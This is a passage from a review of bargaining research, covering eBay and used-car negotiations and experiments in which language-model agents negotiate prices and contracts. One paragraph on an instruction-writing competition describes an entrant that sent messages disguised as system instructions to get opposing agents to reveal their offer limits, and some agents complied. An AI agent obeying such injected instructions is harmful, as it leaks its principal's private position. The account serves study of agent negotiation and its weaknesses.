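The relative fall in failures was probably somewhat smaller among people who sent messages. Their negotiations succeeded less often than others even with messages, so more than 60 percent would have failed without them. A 7.7-point gain in the success rate would then reduce failures by less than 13 percent. However, Backus and colleagues point out that some of these failures were unavoidable because no price would have suited both sides. Messages would look more effective if one could count only the avoidable failures. Some people may also have used messages to arrange a sale outside eBay and avoid its fees, and the data would record such a sale as a failure.

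Of the messages the researchers analysed, 94 percent were the first in their negotiation, so most people sent just a single note with a price. The gain on eBay was still larger than the gain from a single price request in the experiment by Onderstal and colleagues. However, the experiment's figure is an average over all negotiations in which sellers could send a request, while the eBay figure covers only people who chose to write.

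### How sellers learned what to write

People began sending messages within days, but the effect on sales grew over about four weeks before levelling off. Backus and colleagues suspected that users had to learn what to write, so they examined 209,658 German messages from the first ten weeks.

The researchers counted every pair of consecutive words in each week's messages and measured how much the mix of pairs differed between weeks. Their measure is 0 if two weeks have the same mix and 1 if they have no word pair in common. Sellers' messages gradually became more like those of the tenth week, and the changes got smaller over time. The pattern was strongest among sellers who wrote often and absent among those who wrote only once. Buyers' messages as a whole showed no such trend. Only 496 buyers sent five or more messages, compared with 3,351 sellers, so few buyers had much chance to learn.

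Messages that resembled those of the tenth week were also more likely to lead to a sale. Messages with an identical mix of word pairs had an estimated success rate 6.6 percentage points higher than messages with no resemblance. This is close to the 7.7 points in the main experiment, but it is weaker evidence that the wording increased sales, because better sellers may have written this kind of message and closed more deals for other reasons. When the researchers compared messages by the same seller, the estimate fell to 4.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

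Experienced sellers more often wrote about their costs, including eBay's commission of around 10 percent. A buyer who has never sold on eBay may not know that the seller receives only about 54 euros from a 60-euro sale. If the seller needs to keep 57 euros, an offer of 60 is too low, and the seller can explain why by mentioning the commission. This is also easier to believe than a claim about the seller's private limit, because the buyer can look up the fee. Less experienced sellers tended to praise the product and write more effusively. Backus and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations based on costs worked well and warm language was counterproductive.

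The messages may also have made people more generous, as some of the laboratory experiments with talk suggest. A buyer who has exchanged a few words with a seller might be willing to pay a little more. Backus and colleagues can't separate this effect from a change in what the two sides believed about each other. This matters because generosity can create a mutually acceptable price where there was none, whereas better information only helps the two sides find one that already existed.

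### Estimating limits at used-car auctions

American car dealers buy much of their stock at wholesale auctions, where about 15 million cars a year come up for sale. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) studied about 265,000 attempted sales at six auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The sellers were other dealers or large owners such as banks and rental companies.

Each seller sets a secret reserve price, and bidders then push the price up until only one remains. If the bidding stops below the reserve, the highest bidder may bargain with the seller, with the final bid as the opening offer. A member of the auction house's staff usually telephones the seller, who can accept, quit or make a counteroffer. The staff member then calls the buyer with any counteroffer. The calls are typically two or three hours apart. Most negotiations are short, but one pair went through ten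 stages before agreeing on $13,600 for a car on which bidding had stopped at $11,000.

The auction helps reveal the buyers' limits. A bidder should stay in until the price reaches their limit and then drop out, so bidding stops at about the second-highest limit. Larsen could estimate the distribution of individual limits from many such prices and the usual number of bidders. He first adjusted for differences between cars that both sides could see.

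Larsen could only bound the sellers' limits. A seller who accepts 6,000 dollars must have a limit of 6,000 or less, and one who walks away from that price must have a limit of at least 6,000. A seller who makes a counteroffer of 6,500 could have a limit above or below 6,000. Suppose 56 percent of sellers accept a certain price, 20 percent walk away and 24 percent make a counteroffer. The share with limits below that price is then between 56 and 80 percent. Larsen obtained this range for an offer 1,000 dollars below the level that a car's characteristics would predict.

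These bounds don't assume a particular equilibrium, which is useful because theory allows so many. They rely on sellers never accepting less than their limit and never walking away from a price above it. Larsen also assumes that buyers' and sellers' limits are independent after accounting for the car's characteristics.

### How much surplus used-car dealers lose

When dealers were selling, about 65 percent of the negotiations ended in a deal. The figure would have been 82 to 87 percent if every buyer who valued the car more than the seller did had bought it. About half to two thirds of the failures were therefore missed deals of this kind. Together with a small cost of bargaining, they lost 422 to 1,139 dollars per negotiation, or 17 to 23 percent of the available surplus. For cars sold by banks, rental companies and other large owners, the loss was 12 to 20 percent.

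The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem explains little of this loss. Larsen used the estimated limits to calculate the best result that any voluntary, unsubsidised procedure could achieve. The best procedure would lose only 9 to 59 dollars per dealer negotiation, at most about a seventh of the actual loss. This unavoidable loss is much smaller than the 16 percent that occurs when limits are evenly spread, because most sellers' limits are well below most buyers'. The best procedure would still miss some worthwhile deals, but mainly those with little to gain.

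The rest may arise because the dealers play an inefficient equilibrium, or because alternating offers waste surplus however people play. The ideal procedure might also be too complicated to use, since it requires everyone to know the distribution of limits and to understand why honest reports are in their interest. Larsen can't tell these explanations apart. Private information could still be the underlying cause, because these problems might all disappear if the two sides knew each other's limits.

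According to Larsen's estimates, letting the seller make one final offer would capture more of the total surplus than the existing bargaining does, but the average buyer would gain $474 to $649 instead of $822 to $845. The calculation assumes that sellers know the distribution of buyers' limits and never reopen negotiations after a refusal.

Ordinary negotiations may lose more of the surplus than these post-auction ones, because the auction has already selected the bidder willing to pay most. Larsen estimated that the loss would rise to between 39 and 45 percent if sellers bargained with randomly chosen buyers.

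### The people who carry the offers

The record of a used-car negotiation contains only prices and decisions, but the employee who telephones an offer can also explain it, encourage a reply or choose when to call. Larsen, Lu and Zhang examined tens of thousands of these negotiations in *Intermediaries in Bargaining* to see whether it mattered who made the calls. High-performing employees were 22 percent more likely to close a deal than low-performing ones. They did so by helping the two sides agree sooner, not by pressing sides that disagreed to keep going.

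Unlike the mediator in the model by Jarque and colleagues, these employees pass on every offer. The difference in their results therefore suggests that the same exchange of prices can end differently depending on who relays it. It is hard to say more without recordings of the calls, and a log of offers alone would make these negotiations look more indirect than they are.

### Worthwhile deals that fail on eBay

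Freyberger and Larsen had no auction to draw on, so they estimated how many eBay deals were worthwhile from the offers themselves. They compare negotiations over the same product at the same list price. Suppose two sellers each ask 300 dollars. One buyer opens at 200 and eventually makes a deal, while another opens at 290 and doesn't. Freyberger and Larsen assume that a buyer who opens higher has a higher limit, and that the buyer and seller then have at least as much to gain from trading. Under that assumption, if the first pair had a worthwhile deal, the second pair did too, even though they didn't reach it.

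For a popular mobile phone, 27.6 percent of negotiations ended in a sale, but the method implies that a sale could have benefited both sides in at least 50.8 percent. At least 46 percent of those negotiations therefore failed. Across the 36 products, this minimum failure rate ranged from 18 to 54 percent, with a median of 37 percent.

| Record | Negotiations ending in a deal | Worthwhile deals that failed | Surplus lost |
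|---|---|---|---|
| eBay Germany, 2016 | 44% | not estimated | not estimated |
| Used cars sold by dealers | 65% | 21–26% | 17–23% |
| eBay, 36 products, 2012–13 | 30% | at least 37% for the median product | not estimated |

The eBay estimate depends heavily on the second assumption. In the example, the seller who refused 290 might have had a limit of 295, while the seller who accepted a lower price had a limit of 190. If the buyer who offered 290 could go no higher, no worthwhile deal was lost. When Freyberger and Larsen assumed only that a higher opening offer makes a worthwhile deal more likely, the results were consistent with almost no worthwhile deals being lost. They prefer the stronger assumption because it gives a useful answer and the data do not contradict it, but it could still be wrong.

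They also compared negotiations with and without messages. At least 35 percent of worthwhile deals failed with messages, and at least 39 percent failed without them. Only two products had enough data for this comparison, and the difference was not statistically significant. Negotiators also chose whether to send messages, so the result is much weaker evidence about the effect of talk than the German experiment.

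Experience did not clearly help bargainers reach deals. At least 36 percent of worthwhile deals failed among more experienced buyers, compared with at least 31 percent among less experienced ones. For sellers, experience made almost no difference. Experienced buyers may bargain harder because they know they can find another seller. But since these figures are lower bounds, the true failure rate could be higher among less experienced buyers.

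### Inference without known limits

The German experiment shows that messages led to more sales, but not how much surplus those sales added. In laboratory experiments, talk helped most with deals that had little surplus. If eBay follows a similar pattern, the gain in efficiency would be smaller than the gain in sales. An enthusiastic message might also persuade a buyer to pay more than the item turns out to be worth to them, and that sale would still count as a success in the data.

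Opponent models are also hard to evaluate from these records. A seller who refuses $60 for a bicycle may be unwilling to take less than $65, may wrongly believe the buyer will pay $80, or may be annoyed by the buyer's first offer, and the record is the same in each case. Researchers can use the records to test how well a model predicts the next offer, but not whether it has estimated the seller's limit correctly.

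The limits depend on what else people can buy or sell. A buyer who values a phone at 220 dollars but expects to find the same phone elsewhere for 200 has a limit of 200 in this negotiation. Larsen holds such alternatives fixed when he calculates the loss. If a better procedure made every other sale easier too, buyers and sellers would have better alternatives and therefore different limits. The same problem arises in predicting the effect of messages in a market where everybody writes them. In Germany, so few people wrote messages that they probably had little influence on anyone else's prices or listings.

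NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, an overview of the eBay research, adds that the stakes are small for negotiated sales and that the goods vary widely. Two used cameras with the same list price may differ in ways that the buyer and seller can see in the photographs but a researcher can't see in the data. If a buyer offers more for the better camera and its seller also insists on more, the higher offer is not evidence of a larger surplus.

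## Language-model agents measured against bargaining theory

A language-model agent is a large language model that receives its role and payoffs in written instructions and then makes offers, usually with messages. In most bargaining experiments with language models, an agent plays each side and the researcher assigns the limits.

### A supply contract with a known equilibrium

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had language-model agents play a bargaining game whose equilibrium can be computed. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over the quantity and the total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. The two sides take turns for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

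The best quantity equals the average demand. Actual demand varies around that average with a standard deviation of 10, so some units may go unsold. If demand is normally distributed, the surplus is about $2,161 when demand is high and $961 when it is low. Both sides of every pair therefore know that a worthwhile deal exists.

A buyer with high demand still has a reason to hide it. Suppose the seller offers 80 units for 4,000 dollars or 40 units for 1,800. A high-demand buyer expects to gain about 561 dollars from the large order and 600 from the small one, so it orders 40 units, and the buyer and seller together lose 961 dollars of surplus. The seller can prevent this by charging less for the large order or by making the small one less attractive.

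In equilibrium, the two sides agree immediately if the buyer makes the first offer. If the seller does, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

Liang and Xu tested a strong, a middling and a weak model from each of three companies:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini
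- Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B

They ran 9,840 negotiations. The main results come from 2,160 of these, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself and could send messages.

| Models | Agreement | Rounds | Efficiency before delay | Efficiency after delay | Deals that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
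| Strongest three | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Middle three | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest three | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

### Why the agents took so long

The agents lost between 21 and 34 percent of the possible surplus to delay, depending on the discount factors in the instructions. The loss was smallest when both sides had a factor of 0.9 and largest when the buyer's was 0.4. A buyer with a factor of 0.4 keeps only 16 percent of its gain if it agrees in the third round, yet pairs with such a buyer took 2.63 rounds on average.

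These losses are notional, because a round between two agents takes only seconds. Liang and Xu treat them as a stress test. When they removed all mention of discounting from the instructions, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, and efficiency before counting delay losses barely changed. Discounting had evidently made the agents hurry a little, but much less than it should have.

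Liang and Xu attribute the extra rounds to rules of thumb, especially in the sellers' opening offers. These averaged 60.5 units, about halfway between the quantities that would suit a high-demand buyer and a low-demand one. A contract for 60 units would realise about 83 percent of the surplus with a high-demand buyer and 62 percent with a low-demand one. But these opening offers can't explain most of the delay, because negotiations lasted just as long when buyers made the first offer, and those buyers asked for nearly the right quantity, averaging 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. The two sides probably spent the extra rounds haggling over the payment.

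Some buyers did behave strategically, as theory predicts. Liang and Xu classified the agents' reasoning turn by turn and found that low-demand buyers tried to signal their low demand in 65 percent of turns, on average. High-demand buyers pretended to have low demand in 14 percent, but they did so least when they were impatient, which is when the equilibrium incentive to pretend is strongest.

When the researchers let GPT-5.2 reason longer before each move, bargaining took an average of 2.53 rounds, down from 2.95. Efficiency after accounting for delay rose from 71 to 79 percent, while efficiency before accounting for delay did not change significantly.

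### Agreements that should not have happened

Every agent had instructions to reject a contract that would lose it money. The strongest models always complied, but nearly one in five of the weakest models' deals broke this rule. Counting these deals as failures lowers the success rate from 98.9 to 92.5 percent.

Buyers made most of the mistakes, perhaps because their calculation is harder. A seller only has to multiply the quantity by 30, but a low-demand buyer has to account for the chance that demand falls short of its order. If it orders 40 units, selling them all at 60 dollars each would bring in 2,400 dollars, but its expected revenue is only about 2,161. A buyer that expected 2,400 might agree to pay 2,300 and lose 139 dollars on average.

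Deals in which one side lost money were concentrated in two models. They made up 36 percent of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 20 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's, but only 3 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are the only two of the nine models that don't reason before they answer. They are also the oldest, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning or general ability made the difference.

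### Who gets the surplus

The agents divided the surplus more evenly than they would in equilibrium. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 facing a seller with 0.9 should get about 13 percent of the surplus, but agents playing that buyer got 40 percent. With the discount factors swapped, buyers got 71 percent instead of 91 percent.

The division of the surplus also depended on which company made the model. Buyers averaged 40 percent of the surplus in negotiations between OpenAI models, 50 percent between Google's and 70 percent between Alibaba's. The most lopsided result was for Qwen3-Max, which took 91 percent as the buyer against a copy of itself.

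Liang and Xu also paired the three strongest models with one another in a further 1,440 negotiations. Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent of the surplus as a seller and got about 60 percent as a buyer, which suggests that it is more a weak seller than a strong buyer. Gemini 3 Pro did best in both roles even though it had split the surplus almost evenly with its own copy, so a model's results against itself are a poor guide to how it will do against others.

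### The same negotiations without messages

Liang and Xu then repeated all 2,160 negotiations without messages, so the agents could only make numerical offers, accept or refuse. This directly compared bargaining with and without talk, because the agents, limits and rules stayed the same.

| | Offers and messages | Offers only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |
| Efficiency before delay | 95.4% | 92.8% |
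| Buyer's share of the surplus | 53.5% | 54.8% |

Without messages, the failure rate rose from 1.1 to 3.6 percent, and deals took slightly longer. The three strongest models still agreed every time. Most of the lost efficiency came from Qwen3-32B, which fell from 96 to 86 percent, and GPT-4o-mini, which fell from 85 to 75 percent. GPT-5-mini accounted for most of the added delay, going from 2.43 to 3.63 rounds. For the other models, messages made little difference to efficiency or delay.

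The average division stayed nearly constant, but some models changed in opposite directions. Removing messages raised the buyer's share from 42 to 51 percent for GPT-5-mini and from 40 to 64 percent for GPT-4o-mini. It lowered the share from 51 to 46 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 54 to 50 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Messages had therefore helped sellers in the two OpenAI models and buyers in the two Google models. The remaining five models showed no detectable change. GPT-4o-mini's result is hard to interpret because its buyers' share also rose from 20 to 45 percent when the researchers merely removed discounting from the instructions.

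This game is easier than most for bargainers who don't talk. Neither side has to work out whether a deal is possible, and an offer contains a quantity as well as a payment. A buyer's request for 42 units nearly reveals that its demand is low, which is much more than a seller learns from a 50-dollar bid for a bicycle. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studies sales in which only the price is negotiable, and varies which side knows the other's limit.

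### A tournament with some hopeless cases

Bergemann and colleagues also tested whether agents can walk away for good when no worthwhile deal is available. They ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations over second-hand and retail goods. Five models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3) each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items. For 200 of these items, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so no price could suit both. All the models could send messages, and their instructions included bargaining advice, such as to open aggressively and concede gradually.

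The table covers the 400 items on which both sides could gain. The surplus figures are averages over completed deals.

| Model | Surplus as buyer | Deals as buyer | Surplus as seller | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

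o3 got the best terms and the most deals in both roles, although a tough bargainer might be expected to get better terms but fewer deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded 55 percent of the remaining distance to its limit each round, more than any other seller.

The bicycle example shows how this can work. A seller with a limit of 40 dollars who follows o3's averages asks 121.60, then 76.72, then 56.52. A seller who opens at 80 and concedes at the same rate asks 80, 58 and 48.10. By the third ask, a buyer with a limit of 70 can accept either seller's price, but the first seller gets about 8 dollars more. The large concessions matter as much as the opening. If the first seller gave up only 20 percent of the distance to its limit each round, it would need six asks to get below 70, and the buyer might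 have left by then. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which conceded most slowly as a seller, also took a large share of the surplus but closed the fewest deals.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, conceded too fast as a buyer. It used up two thirds of its remaining room to raise its offer each round and quit bargaining soonest, so it paid more and missed more deals. It probably missed deals because a buyer who concedes this fast has almost nothing left to offer after a few rounds. If the seller is still asking too much, the buyer walks away before the price has had time to fall.

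In theory, rational buyers would wait for the next price cut, especially in this tournament, where waiting carried no penalty until the tenth round. Some models held out better than others. As a seller, o3 took 88 percent of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68 percent from a copy of itself.

The tournament can't show that the opening price caused o3's success, because it included only five models and o3 differs from the others in many ways. A better test would have one model open at several prices. Some support does come from bargaining without language. According to Bergemann and colleagues, agents that Green and Plunkett (2022) trained on eBay records outperformed people by opening more aggressively and bargaining longer.

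When no deal could benefit both sides, the models usually walked away. However, o3's tough bargaining as a buyer led GPT-4.1 to sell below its limit in 11.5 percent of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. As a seller, o3 never went below its own limit in these cases.

### Imitation and reward

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to teach two small models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, to bargain. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiating with itself. They then bargained with GPT-4.1 and trained by reinforcement learning, using a score for each negotiation as the reward.

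Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in most conditions, but usually made them agree less often. When the larger model sold to GPT-4.1, its deal rate fell from 97 to 49 percent. Reinforcement learning raised the deal rate to 99 percent, but the seller's share of the surplus returned to 40 percent, almost exactly its original level.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute this reversal to how the models were scored. A model could earn up to 1.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers, and up to 1 point for its share of the surplus. It earned no surplus points if it walked away, for whatever reason, or accepted a loss. A seller with a minimum price of 40 dollars therefore scored the same whether it refused or accepted 35, and risked losing points if it refused 45 and held out for more. This pushed the models towards closing deals. When no deal was worthwhile, the smaller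 model, selling to GPT-4.1, still agreed to one in 4 percent of cases before training, 0.5 percent after imitation and 4 percent again after reinforcement learning.

Undoing the effect of imitation was partly an improvement for the larger model as a seller. Before training, it captured about 38 percent of the available surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero. After imitation, its share per deal averaged at most 68 percent in every price range and it reached deals in only 49 percent of cases, so it captured at most 34 percent of the total.

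The smaller model's results as a buyer are harder to explain by the score alone. Imitation had raised its share of the surplus per deal from 22 to 41 percent and its rate of agreement from 54 to 70 percent, so it captured about 28 percent of the total surplus. After reinforcement learning, its share per deal was 20 percent, so it could have captured no more than 20 percent of the total even if every negotiation had ended in agreement. A score that rewards surplus should have favoured the earlier behaviour. Perhaps the points for valid commands and consistent offers encouraged short, simple negotiations, or perhaps the training worked badly. Bergemann and colleagues propose a penalty for loss-making deals, which would address the bad agreements but not necessarily this loss of bargaining skill.

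### A competition in writing instructions

These experiments compare models under similar instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, instead held a competition in which every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and entrants wrote the instructions. According to Liang and Xu, the competition grew to 182,812 negotiations, with instructions from 286 people. Each agent negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, where only the price was open, and over a lease and a job, which each involved several issues.

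In an early analysis of about 120,000 negotiations, Vaccaro and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.5, rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy). Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals in both kinds of negotiation, but got less from each deal than other agents did, while dominant agents got more. In the negotiations over several issues, the extra deals more than made up for the worse terms.

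Warmth is compatible with the aggressive openings that worked for o3, because it describes how an agent talks, and a friendly agent can still ask for three times its limit. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entrant called Therapist 2.0 that was instructed to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get as much as possible. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value. Other agents often walked away from an openly ruthless entrant called The Art of the Deal.

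Another strong entrant, Inject+Voss, used messages to steal information. It sent what looked like an instruction from the system, asking the other agent to list its opening, middle and final offers and promising that nobody else would see them. Some agents complied. Removing the messages would prevent this attack, though an agent could still mislead its opponent through the prices it offers.

GPT-4o-mini is also the model that did worst in the supply-contract game. Stronger models may be harder to trick and may respond less to a friendly tone. The competition shows how much instructions can matter when every agent runs on the same weak model.

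### Real goods in an office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents traded people's real possessions. In December 2025, the company's Claude model interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, and at what prices. Each employee received a budget of $100. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

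Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences were more than a tenth of the average price, which was about 20 dollars. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for 38 dollars in one version of the market, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for 65 dollars in another.

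The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as fair as those made by Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Instructions mattered less here than in the competition. People who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell significantly more, pay less or get higher prices after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices, possibly because the employees were writing instructions for a market of colleagues and had little incentive to design a winning strategy. An agent could also reveal its owner's position without being asked. In one conversation Anthropic published, a buyer's agent advertised for a bicycle and told the whole market it could spend up to 100 dollars.

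The employees' limits came from what they told the interviewer, so the market was more realistic than an experiment with assigned limits. But Anthropic reports sales and prices, not how much of the possible surplus the agents realised. Several buyers could also compete for one item, so a higher price did not always result from better bargaining between two sides.

### Newer models

The experiments above all used models released in 2025 or earlier. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.7 in trade and bargaining games that vary what an agent may know about the other side.

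*TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tested each agent in 1,800 price negotiations, suggests that strong models now differ little in how often they reach a deal. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 98.2 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99.7 percent. Opus 4.7 still had the higher overall score, 0.660 against 0.639, because it did better in the deals it made.

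## Language-model agents: knowledge of the opponent and the effect of messages

When researchers gave language-model agents information about the other side's limit in 2026, the agents often did worse with it. Knowing the limit should get a bargainer a better price than guessing. In the earlier example of a seller who can name only one price, knowing the buyer's exact limit nearly doubled the seller's expected gain.

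In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had copies of the same model buy and sell ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. The buyer and seller played the sealed-offer game for up to six rounds and sent a message with each price. The researchers varied whether each agent knew the other's limit or only the range it came from. Each of the five models played 80 negotiations under each of the four conditions. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero.

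| Model | Both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

Whenever only one side knew the other's limit, the uninformed side got more than half of the surplus. In theory the informed side should get most of it, although theorists derived that prediction for somewhat different protocols. The last column shows how the informed side's share changed relative to negotiations in which neither side knew the other's limit. Telling only the seller lowered the seller's share by 15 to 19 percentage points, and telling only the buyer lowered the buyer's share by 6 to 21 points.

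At least 97.5 percent of the negotiations ended in a deal under every condition, but this is weak evidence of skill because a worthwhile deal always existed. For rice, the seller's limit lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a price of $2.10 was acceptable to every possible pair. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem therefore does not rule out fully efficient trade here.

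### Why the ignorant side did better

Miceli-Barone and colleagues traced the result to the agents' offers, which they measured as fractions of the surplus. The next table applies the average offers to the bicycle, with a seller's limit of 40 dollars and a buyer's limit of 70. The price is the midpoint of the last bid and the last ask.

| Who knows the other's limit | First and last bid | First and last ask | Price |
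|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 43.60, 54.40 | 66.40, 53.50 | 53.95 |
| Only the seller | 31.30, 50.80 | 64.60, 49.60 | 50.20 |
| Only the buyer | 46.00, 60.70 | 83.80, 58.90 | 59.80 |

A buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit opens at 31.30, a price the seller could never accept. In the experiment, 66 percent of ignorant buyers and 71 percent of ignorant sellers opened beyond the other side's limit. When both sides knew both limits, only 5 to 7 percent did. The ignorant agents then made larger concessions than fully informed pairs, but their opening offers were so extreme that they still did better.

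Ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position, and the researchers compare it to Schelling's remark that weakness in bargaining is often strength. But the informed side could have made equally extreme offers, since a buyer who knows that the seller's limit is 40 can still open at 31.30. Instead, informed agents opened a little more generously than they did when both sides were informed, and then conceded more. The uninformed seller in the table comes down by almost 25 dollars, so an informed buyer might have done better by keeping its bid low and waiting.

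The agents' assigned roles may have contributed to this. The rice seller's instructions, for example, described a market vendor who wanted competitive prices and a modest profit. A seller with that aim has little reason to push for 69 dollars after learning the buyer would pay 70. The result also depends on the model. With Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model, sellers did better than buyers in every condition, whichever side knew more.

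### An opponent that gives way

Knowing the limit helped a great deal against another kind of opponent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, describe TERMS-Bench, in which the agent negotiates a price with a computer program. The program has a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The program sets its own offers, and a language model only puts them into words.

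In one experiment, GPT-5 captured 56 percent of the available surplus when it received no messages and did not know how the program makes decisions or what its urgency, stance and limit were. Its share rose to 64 percent when the researchers told it everything except the limit, and to 97 percent when they told it the limit too.

The program's behaviour explains much of the contrast with the rice trades. It never accepts a price beyond its limit, but it moves towards that limit each round and becomes more willing to accept as the deadline approaches. An agent that knows the limit only has to make an offer just inside it and wait. In the rice trades, the opponent was another language model that had opened with an extreme demand, and the informed agent couldn't be sure how far it would come down. To profit from knowing a limit, an agent also needs to know whether the other side will settle near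 it.

GPT-4o-mini gained nothing from the same information. It captured 20 percent of the surplus with no information about the program and 18 percent with full information, even though it restated the program's limit, urgency and stance almost perfectly.

### Knowing what the other side wants

When a negotiation covers several terms, knowing the other side's priorities should help an agent find good trades. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this with a car sale covering ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value and warranty. Two copies of Qwen3-235B played the buyer and the seller, with randomly drawn priorities. An informed agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities and advice on using them as leverage.

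The researchers ran 100 negotiations under each condition. They scored each deal for each side from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, that side's ideal contract.

| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

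Among completed deals, informing only the seller raised the buyer's average score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. If failed negotiations count as zero, the buyer's average barely changed, from 0.57 to 0.56, and the seller's fell from 0.39 to 0.31.

But the rise in failures could be due to chance. In a separate batch with neither side informed, only 5 percent of negotiations failed, compared with 13 percent in the table. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, failures hardly changed, while the buyer's score rose by 0.070 and the seller's fell by 0.016. The seller did not benefit from knowing what the buyer wanted with either model.

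Before each offer, another language model read the agent's reasoning and listed what the agent believed about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and the direction in which that side wanted to move it. Halfway through a negotiation, informed buyers scored above 0.7 on this measure. Their instructions contained this information, so the score shows that they paid attention to it. Agents without the information also scored above chance, and they could have learned about the other side only from the conversation.

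To see how the agents used these beliefs, the researchers compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. *Concession* is the sum of the changes in the direction the agent believed the other side wanted. *Own gain* is the average change on the terms that mattered most to the agent, counted as positive when the change favored it. If a seller cuts the price because it thinks the buyer cares about price, and in the same offer moves the delivery date back to suit itself, the price cut is a concession and the later date counts toward the seller's own gain.

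Agents' own gain from a concession was usually close to zero or negative. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. However, own gain can undervalue a concession. If price is a top priority for both sides, a price cut automatically lowers the seller's own gain. The measure also leaves out anything the concession persuades the other side to give back in its next offer.

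The contracts also suggest that sellers gave too much away. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got about the same price as sellers who got their preference; the average difference was less than $1,000. Across 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed either side's concern about price.

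The instructions may have encouraged this generosity, since they told every agent that making a deal was important and that it should seriously consider reasonable offers. But they also told informed agents to concede what the other side valued only in exchange for something they wanted.

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to enforce such exchanges. Before each offer, an agent had to fill in a template with a term to concede, a term to demand in return and the resulting package. When both sides were informed, deals were about as far from the Pareto frontier with the template as without it. The failure rate rose from 13 to 20 percent, an increase within the variation between batches.

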